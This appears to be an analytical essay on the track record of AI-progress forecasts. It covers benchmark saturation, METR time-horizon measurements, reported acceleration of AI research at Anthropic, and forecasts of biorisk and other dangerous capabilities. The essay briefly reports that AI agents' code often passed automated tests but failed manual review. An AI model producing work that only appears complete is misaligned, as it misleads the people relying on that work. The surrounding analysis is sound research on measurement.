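Forecasters learn little from a saturated benchmark. Suppose one forecaster expects the odds that AI solves a typical problem to rise fivefold in a year, and another expects them to rise twentyfold. The difference between their forecasts depends on the starting score:

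| Score at the start | Forecast if odds rise fivefold | Forecast if odds rise twentyfold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 30 points |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 12 points |
| 95% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.7 points |

The result will probably show which forecaster was closer if the benchmark score starts at 5%, but if it starts at 95%, both will look accurate even though they disagree greatly about AI. On a benchmark of 50 problems, one faulty problem is worth 2 points, about three times the difference between their forecasts from 95%.

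The FrontierMath tier went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in fourteen months, which left time for only one full round of one-year forecasts. Question writers can switch to a harder benchmark, but then forecasters have no past scores to extrapolate, as happened with MATH in 2021.

A benchmark can also stop being useful well below 100%. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The result for 2025 was 80.9%, and the people who had forecast 88% can't tell how much of their error came from these faults.

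### Too few long tasks

METR's task time horizon has no built-in maximum, but METR can measure it well only by using some tasks the model can solve and some it can't, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the longest tasks that METR's estimate of its time horizon, about 12 hours, had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

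The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that is more than 14 months of progress, so two forecasts that differed by a year's progress could both have been inside the interval. Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year, 24 hours, was already inside it in February.

METR (2026) had tried to fix this problem a few weeks earlier, in January, by increasing its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This reduced the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the larger collection as nearly saturated.

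The uncertainty about human times affects shorter tasks too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and a trend extrapolation treats them as equal. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. Someone can therefore correctly forecast a ten-point rise in a score without knowing how much better AI has become.

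Forecasts of how fast time horizons grow are less vulnerable to these errors than forecasts of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people would make the time horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting people's failed attempts would lengthen them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and AI progress look slower than it was.

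METR's original chart ended with Mythos in May 2026. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. As another solution, one of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person.

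Correcting measurements can also create problems for forecasters. In March 2026 METR fixed a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, which changed the figures even though the models were the same. Anyone scoring an old forecast has to decide whether to use the figures available at the time of the forecast or the corrected ones.

### When the pace of progress changes

Suppose a forecaster has learned that some quantity doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate for time horizons. They will expect it to grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. If it has started doubling every three and a half months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or about 10.8. A time horizon of one hour would reach nearly 11 hours instead of the expected 3 hours 17 minutes. After two years, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 10.8.

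The forecaster might not notice the error quickly, because after six months the forecast would be too low by a factor of only 1.8. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 2.3 times the lower end of its interval, and a measurement that imprecise could not reliably reveal an error that small.

The growth rate of time horizons has changed by about this much. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts) made up a sizable share of spending on computation. Forecasters who notice that a trend has changed still have to guess how long the new one will last.

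Progress may since have sped up again. METR staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

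The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. A quantity that used to double every four months would grow 15-fold in a year with a speed-up of 1.3, and 512-fold with a speed-up of 3.

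This uncertainty also makes it hard to grade people who forecast the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's best estimate suggests this was too low, but the top of Greenblatt's range is still plausible. People outside Anthropic also see less of the evidence. Including the company's unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

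### Whether AI caused the acceleration

AI progress sped up even before AI could help much with research. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several growth curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

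*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun on LessWrong in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have the same cause as an earlier speed-up of about the same size, mainly at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with the earlier one, because they were too weak at the time. On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

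If Anthropic caught up with a training method, its progress may settle at a new steady pace that forecasters can learn. If AI is instead speeding up the research, better models should speed it up further, and forecasts based on past growth will keep being too low unless something else slows progress. METR favors the second explanation, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence.

Progress may also have jumped and then continued at a moderately faster pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits METR's published graph with a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. The fit looks good, but the measurement errors are large and there are few models, so several explanations fit about equally well.

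### Benchmark scores and real work

Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores may not show what AI can do outside a test, which is what most people want to know. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks whose answers are easy to check, so AI tends to improve fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Developers also try to score well on well-known benchmarks. METR suggests that the acceleration may look smaller with other companies' models included because those models are more tuned to benchmarks than Anthropic's. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

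METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a similar problem in programming, where an AI agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

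Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but Fable averaged 82% of the employee standard and Astra 65%. Someone who had predicted both index scores perfectly would have had no reason to expect a 17-point difference on these tasks.

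On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Two Claude models did better at analyzing a data center, where they reached a contractor's level. All the tasks came from one organization, so the gap could be larger or smaller in other kinds of work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a much larger gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. Naam estimated METR-style time horizons from the same models' scores on the capabilities index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

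The comparison may exaggerate the gap because some real tasks are impossible for an agent, such as those that need a file it can't access. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no agent can complete more than 80%, and the 80% time horizon will be close to zero however capable the agent is. The gap is less extreme when measured at a lower success rate. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

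Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% time horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. Forecasters could learn to adjust for a steady gap, but if he is right, those who adjust for this year's gap will still expect too much from next year's scores.

### Revenue, coding speed-up and graded work

Forecasters can use other measures when benchmarks saturate. Revenue, for example, has no ceiling near its present level and shows that customers find AI worth paying for. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

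Todd points out that this apparent acceleration may reflect a change in market shares. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays constant. Forecasters would need to predict each company's revenue separately to avoid mistaking this for a change in AI progress. Revenue also depends on prices and competition, so it can change for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

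Coding speed-up bears more directly on whether AI is accelerating research, but it is hard to measure. Many programmers now refuse to join METR's trials, and those who join often run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done. Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and people's poor calibration on similar surveys.

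Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer the research speed-up at Anthropic from company data, but other METR staff disagree with his assumptions. Producing more code does not speed up research by the same factor. If half the work on a project is coding and nobody can speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double the number of projects a team can finish.

Researchers can also have people grade AI's work on real projects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The benchmark is still far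 from saturated. But the newer models also ran with better supporting software, so forecasters can't attribute the whole increase to the models. They also have only a few results to estimate a trend from.

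## Whether accuracy improved from round to round

One-year forecasts of benchmark scores were closer to the results in 2023 and 2025 than in 2022. Whether feedback caused the improvement is much less clear, because the rounds had different forecasters and mostly different benchmarks. The few people and platforms that answered twice have mixed records, and AI has already exceeded several forecasts for the end of 2026.

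### Smaller errors, less bias and better ranges

Forecasters can improve by making smaller errors, by no longer erring in one direction, or by giving ranges that contain the result about as often as the forecasters say they will. They can do one without the others. For example, a group can lose its bias and still miss by just as much.

Ranges are the hardest forecasts to compare between rounds, because the 2022 ranges came from the Hypermind crowd's combined forecast and the 2025 ranges came from individual AI Digest respondents who chose to give them. The apparent improvement is large: two of the crowd's four 90% ranges contained the result, compared with about 81% of the respondents' 80% ranges for benchmarks. The respondents' ranges for revenue were much less reliable.

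Practice may still help people set wider ranges. In 2022, Steinhardt and the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave almost the same median forecast, about 80%, for the best score on the MATH benchmark in 2024. He put his 95th percentile at 97.5%, and they put theirs at 95%. He attributed the difference to having practiced calibration more. The result fell inside both ranges, so we can't tell from it whose range was better.

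### Forecast progress compared with actual progress

Errors in percentage points are also hard to compare, because scores moved much further on some benchmarks than on others, and because a point means more near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Both problems shrink if we convert scores to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and divide the gain that forecasters expected by the gain that occurred:

progress ratio = (log-odds of forecast − log-odds of starting score) / (log-odds of result − log-odds of starting score)

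A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right. A ratio below 1 means forecasters expected too little progress, and a ratio above 1 means they expected too much. On MATH in 2022, the starting score was 6.9% (log-odds of −2.60), the forecast was 12.7% (−1.93), and the result was 50.3% (0.01). Forecasters expected a gain of 0.67 in log-odds and the actual gain was 2.61, so the ratio is 0.26.

| Forecaster and year of result | Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Progress ratio |
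|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2022 | MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.26 |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MMLU | 48.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.43 |
| Hypermind, 2023 | MATH | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 0.70 |
| Hypermind, 2023 | MMLU | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 0.21 |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | MATH | 50.3% | 73% | 69.6% | 1.20 |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | MMLU | 67.5% | 82% | 86.4% | 0.70 |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.52 |
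| AI Digest, 2025 | OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.73 |
| AI Digest, 2025 | FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.99 |
| AI Digest, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.44 |

Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are both wrong by a factor of two, so we can take the geometric mean of these factors as the typical error. The typical error was a factor of 3.0 for Hypermind in 2022, 2.6 for Hypermind in 2023, 1.3 for Steinhardt in 2023 and 1.4 for the AI Digest survey in 2025. The errors were also less one-sided in 2025, when the ratios fell on both sides of 1, than in 2022, when both were far below 1.

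The table is unfair to the 2022 forecasters because it includes their two large misses but omits video recognition and adversarial robustness, where their forecasts were within four points of the result.

### How the starting score changes the answer

The ratio depends heavily on the starting score. Starting from o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 55% raises the forecasters' ratio from 1.44 to about 2.1, which means they expected about twice the progress that occurred. On Cybench, starting from the 45% that a model had already scored lowers the ratio from 0.52 to 0.40.

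The near-perfect ratio of 0.99 on FrontierMath combines two large errors in opposite directions. The ratio was about 0.48 for people who answered before the o3 announcement, with a baseline of 2%, and about 1.48 for those who answered afterwards, with a baseline of 24%.

The earlier round's ratios also depend on the starting score. The MMLU leaderboard in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* includes a version of GPT-3 that scored 53.9% after extra training. Using that score as the start would lower the Hypermind group's 2022 ratio from 0.43 to 0.23. The broad pattern still holds, since no starting score makes the 2022 forecasts look good, but differences of 0.2 or 0.3 between two ratios mean little.

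The formula also assumes that a perfect score is 100%. If a tenth of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty and the real ceiling were 90%, its ratio would be 1.9 instead of 1.44. RE-Bench scores aren't percentages. Epoch AI calculates a maximum average score of about 1.82, and treating scores as shares of that maximum gives a ratio of 0.94. Some respondents forecast scores above the maximum, apparently without checking it.

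The ratio becomes useless when the actual gain is small. If Minerva's MATH score had come out a day later, the actual gain for 2022 would have been zero and the ratio infinite. Log scores avoid this problem and account for the width of each forecaster's range, but we would need every forecaster's full distribution to calculate them.

### Other comparisons between rounds

Two published accounts of the 2023 round seem to disagree, and neither describes forecasters in general. Planned Obsolescence reported that machine learning researchers were getting better at anticipating benchmark scores, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that forecasters again underestimated progress. The first account relies mainly on Steinhardt's forecasts, which were too high on one benchmark and too low on the other. The second is true of the Hypermind crowd, whose forecasts were too low on both.

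Planned Obsolescence also compared the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 and found that the later one's forecasts were less accurate. The 2016 respondents were fairly well calibrated overall, although they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language. In 2022, researchers thought it would take years for AI to write a good high-school history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, but models could do both within months. However, the comparison dates from 2023, before any 2022 forecasts that expected too much progress could be proved wrong.

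The longest series comes from a team that grades itself. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, counting a partly correct one as half:

| Year of prediction | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 44% | 75% | 69% | 50% | 61% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

The team scored 58% over the first four years and 56% over the last four. With only six to ten predictions a year, chance alone would typically move the yearly score by about 16 points, which is more than it actually moved. So there is no sign that eight years of public grading made the team more accurate.

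This isn't a clean test of learning, because the team writes its own predictions, prefers unlikely events, and may have chosen harder ones as it improved. It also gives no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration. According to the State of AI Report, the team's misses were usually about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which happened later than that. The team's typical mistake was therefore to expect some things too soon, the opposite of the Hypermind crowd's mistake on MATH and MMLU.

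### Forecasters who answered twice

The Hypermind rounds are the most comparable because they used the same platform, benchmarks and prizes in successive years. Hypermind's ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.70 on MATH but fell from 0.43 to 0.21 on MMLU. If forecasters had learned that they generally underestimate language models, they should have improved on both. They may instead have reacted to Minerva's dramatic result on MATH without applying the lesson to other benchmarks.

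Steinhardt did well in 2023, but we can't measure how much he improved, because he published no numerical forecast in 2021. The effort he put into the later forecasts could explain his good result even if he learned nothing from the previous year's surprise.

Metaculus has scores for two series of AI questions, and the average score is lower in the later series. Prieto found no evidence of bias in the earlier series, which had 34 resolved questions. In the later one, forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks. Learning would produce the opposite pattern, but the two series are hard to compare.

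Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but her January 2026 forecasts soon looked too cautious. In *Hurtling through 2026* she mentions that several people whose views she respects had told her in January that the forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish. This feedback came before events could test the forecasts, and it pointed in the wrong direction.

Staff at the AI Futures Project who did well in the 2025 survey planned to enter the 2026 one. If they rank highly again, that would suggest lasting skill, but it wouldn't show that they had improved.

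No published study appears to have tested whether people whose AI forecasts had already been scored did better in the next round than people without scores. The nearest evidence is from the geopolitical tournaments, where returning forecasters were not significantly more accurate than newcomers with the same training.

### Learning and its rivals

Several things changed between 2022 and 2025 besides the amount of feedback, and each would leave a different pattern in the results.

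If forecasters learned from their scores, individuals should become more accurate from round to round, including on benchmarks they had not forecast before. The evidence for this is weak. Hypermind improved on one of two benchmarks, and most individual records cover only one scored round.

A change in who was forecasting fits the results better. In the summer of 2022, Steinhardt and the Hypermind crowd answered the same two questions within weeks of each other. Steinhardt's typical error was a factor of 1.3, and the crowd's was a factor of 2.6. That gap is larger than the crowd's own improvement between years, from 3.0 to 2.6. The AI Digest respondents of 2025 followed AI closely, while most professional forecasters in 2021 worked mainly on other subjects. The improvement from 3.0 to 1.4 could come entirely from comparing different groups.

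The difference between groups can change, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more cautious about AI than experts were, but by spring 2026 the superforecasters on the institute's panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did. Some superforecasters may have learned from the earlier errors, but the panel may not have included the same people as the tournament.

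Forecasters made all the predictions in the table about nine to thirteen months ahead, so shorter lead times cannot explain the improvement on these benchmarks. Lead time does affect bias, though, so the same crowd can seem to expect too much or too little progress depending on which date an analyst checks. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for MATH was 74% for June 2023, which was too high, with a ratio of 1.27. The median for June 2025 was 88%, which was too low, with a ratio of at most 0.69, since models had reached 94.8% by January 2025.

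Forecasters might also have had better trends to extrapolate. If so, they should do best on benchmarks with a long history, and newcomers should do as well as veterans. On RE-Bench, people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement, and the result of 1.13 fell in that range. People who forecast lower often gave little reasoning, and people who forecast higher argued that companies would optimize for such tasks. But forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified, even though it was one of the most closely followed benchmarks. Past scores help only if forecasters use them and the pace of improvement stays similar.

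The questions may have become easier too. If they did, a mechanical baseline would have improved along with the human forecasts. One such baseline, extending the earlier trends in a straight line, would have given about 85% on MATH and 82% on MMLU in 2023. Its typical error would have been a factor of 1.7, smaller than Hypermind's and larger than Steinhardt's. Judging whether people improved between 2022 and 2025 would require the same kind of baseline for every benchmark in both years.

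Prieto's tournament contains a good example of an improvement without any learning. It asked about seven benchmarks for three dates:

| Date of result | Average percentile of the result in the crowd's forecast |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | 80th |
| January 2022 | 67th |
| February 2023 | 50th |

The apparent fall in the crowd's bias over these 20 months can't have come from learning from earlier results, because all 21 questions had closed by mid-April 2021, two months before the first result. For the nearest date, Prieto suspected that forecasters had sometimes stayed too close to the current record. They allowed for more progress by 2023, but on some benchmarks that progress didn't happen. The record on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test, was 90.94% on all three dates. Three of the 2023 questions also excluded models trained on extra data, which would have lowered some results.

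Finally, the improvement could be luck. If forecasting errors within a round have a correlation of 0.5, the two benchmarks from 2022 count as about 1.3 independent questions and the four from 2025 as about 1.6, so comparing the two years uses the equivalent of about three observations. That is enough to show that forecasters had one very bad year, but not that they have improved steadily since then.

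### Whether the pace changed after forecasters had learned it

Forecasters' good results in 2025 did not last. On the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, the expert panel's ratio for the end of 2026 is already at most 0.42, measured from a baseline of the one problem in 15 that individual models had solved. Any higher score this year will lower it further. Before the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, the longest 80% time horizon had already covered about 89% of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, that the institute's panel expected by the end of 2026.

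One explanation is that forecasters had learned the right rate of progress and the rate then changed. Suppose someone knows exactly how fast the logarithm of a quantity has been growing and predicts that it will continue at that pace, but it then grows 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's main estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Their ratio of predicted to actual growth will be 1/1.9, or 0.53. The 2025 survey's ratio on Cybench was almost the same, but many of those forecasters hadn't looked at the trend, so the ratio alone isn't enough to distinguish the two mistakes.

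Comparing each forecast with the trend available at the time helps distinguish forecasting mistakes from changes in the pace of progress. Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was within a point of the trend, so a large error would point to a change of pace. The panel's time-horizon forecast is harder to excuse, because it matched an old doubling time when recent models were already improving faster. A change of pace can't explain the LiveCodeBench Pro error either, because the new score came almost immediately, which means the panelists had underestimated what existing models could nearly do.

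It is too early to compare the overall accuracy of forecasts for 2026 with that of forecasts for 2025, because forecasts that were too high can't be proven wrong until the end of 2026.

### Over-correction and under-reaction

Forecasters who learn they were too cautious still have to decide how far to raise their next forecast. Suppose the Hypermind crowd had corrected its 2023 forecasts by dividing the expected gains by its ratios from the year before. On MMLU, its forecast would have risen from 72.5% to 78%, closer to the result of 86.4%. On MATH, it would have risen from 64.1% to 90%, and the error would have grown from about 5 points to 20. Minerva, the model behind the previous year's jump on MATH, had used several easy improvements at once, so forecasters had little reason to expect another jump of that size.

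Steinhardt made a much smaller correction, raising his MATH median by two points. On MMLU, he considered 83% but settled on 82% in case nobody published a better language model, which turned out to be too low. Both adjustments moved his forecasts away from the results, though too little to matter much. He knew he had underestimated progress in general, but not which forecast he needed to raise.

The jump in FrontierMath forecasts after the o3 announcement is the clearest case of possible over-correction. RE-Bench forecasts also rose, according to Binksmith and colleagues. Raising them was reasonable, since a model that is much better at mathematics may also be better at AI research, but a result on one benchmark is weaker evidence about another. Different people answered before and after the news, so some of the change may not have been a reaction to it.

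When forecasters under-react, their forecasts stay too low from one round to the next, as Hypermind's did on both benchmarks. The panel probably under-reacted too, since it used an old doubling time. But Cotra's errors changed direction. She expected slightly too much progress on most benchmarks in 2025, then too little on time horizons in 2026. She may have become too cautious after 2025, or progress may have sped up. Her 2026 forecast was already somewhat above the long-run trend, which favors the second explanation.

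A forecaster can also under-react and over-react at the same time. Raising all their forecasts after a bad year would then correct the under-reaction but make the over-reaction worse.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive test would randomly divide forecasters into two groups, have both answer the same questions under the same rules every six months, and show only one group its scores. A sudden jump in AI progress would affect both groups, so any consistent difference in accuracy after several rounds would be due to the feedback, as long as people did not drop out of one group faster than the other.

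The organizers could not hide AI news from the group without scores, but they could withhold each person's record, including average error, bias and how often their ranges contained the result. The study would then test whether forecasters learn more from personal feedback than from reading the news, which is the part of the claim that organizers can act on.

A new group should join each round. If returning forecasters who received no scores beat these newcomers, their advantage could come from familiarity with the questions or the loss of weaker participants. If all three groups improved equally, easier questions or better data would be a more likely explanation. The organizers should also publish a trend extrapolation before each round, including its starting scores and how it treats ceilings.

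A reference group could help measure how difficult each round is. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the fifth tournament in a series that compares AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters. Eleven of Metaculus' own bots used the same language model with different ways of searching for information, and their scores were so close that noise could explain the differences. Scores in a study of human learning would probably be noisy too, so the study would need many people and several rounds. With about 250 people in each group, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation.

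Some questions should cover areas where progress is likely to be slow. Otherwise, forecasters might learn only to raise every forecast, and they would seem more skilled whenever AI progressed quickly. A mix of questions about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and other technologies would show whether they had learned when to expect rapid change. Each round should also include a benchmark that nobody has forecast before, to test whether the lessons carry over.

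The nearest existing project to this study is the Forecasting Research Institute's standing expert panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. The institute could divide its 399 experts and superforecasters into two groups of about 200 and detect an improvement of just under 0.3 standard deviations. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. For this study, someone other than the forecasters should also write the rules and score the forecasts.

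## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities and harms

Some forecasting questions are about whether AI will reach a dangerous level of ability or cause harm on a limited scale, rather than about benchmark scores or catastrophe. Few of these questions have resolved, and forecasters' record on them is mixed. Some dangerous abilities arrived years earlier than forecasters expected, but forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. They gave low probabilities to serious cyberattacks, and those attacks did not happen before the deadlines.

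### A biology threshold that AI crossed years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change in thirteen scenarios about what language models could do by early 2026.

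The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of specialists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems. It was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts carry out a dangerous laboratory task, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

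Most survey participants did not expect AI to match the specialists on the test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. Knowledge of the subject did not prevent the error. Of the experts surveyed, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

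A forecaster who gave both of the median expert's answers could have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing the test in time (0.3/1.5). Their 0.3% had to be a weighted average of 1.5% if AI passed and some lower figure if it did not. Once AI passed, the forecaster should have raised their estimate most of the way to 1.5%, unless they decided that the test meant less than they had thought. The fivefold increase also doesn't measure the effect of this ability alone, because AI that passed the test by early 2026 would probably also have improved faster than expected in other ways.

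### A laboratory trial that surprised forecasters in the other direction

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with little instruction. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use language models from mid-2025, a few of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

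| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results match five successes among 76 people and four among 77, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. But a 95% interval for the AI group's success rate is about 2% to 13%, and even the superforecasters' median forecast was above that range.

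Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test of laboratory problem-solving and overestimated how much it would help novices do lab work. The gap between test scores and practical usefulness explains how specialists can make both errors about the same subject. The same gap appears in software.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately started lower than the rest, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

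AI had crossed the earlier study's threshold months before this survey, yet the median starting estimate was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. The comparison is rough, because different people answered and the second study also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but there is no sign that the crossing made forecasters five times as worried. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, forecasters in the second study put the risk at 0.7%, a little over twice their starting estimate. Across the two studies, hypothetical evidence of greater AI ability raised the estimated risk two- to fivefold.

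### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI rated the models before adding safeguards, on a scale from Low to Critical.

| Area | Increase | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
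| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void | |

The average Brier score on the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. This is weak evidence of bias, because three independent events with the forecast probabilities would all happen about 12% of the time.

OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy early in 2025. In April it replaced its rating system, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats unresolved because the new system tracked those dangers differently. The forecast on Metaculus' copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, was 10% at one point. But in July OpenAI rated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and the organizers eventually resolved the question as Yes.

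Many respondents wrote that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI agrees. They also doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI thinks they were wrong about this, because GPT-5.2 seems able to give such help. Active Site's trial makes that conclusion less certain, although it tested older models.

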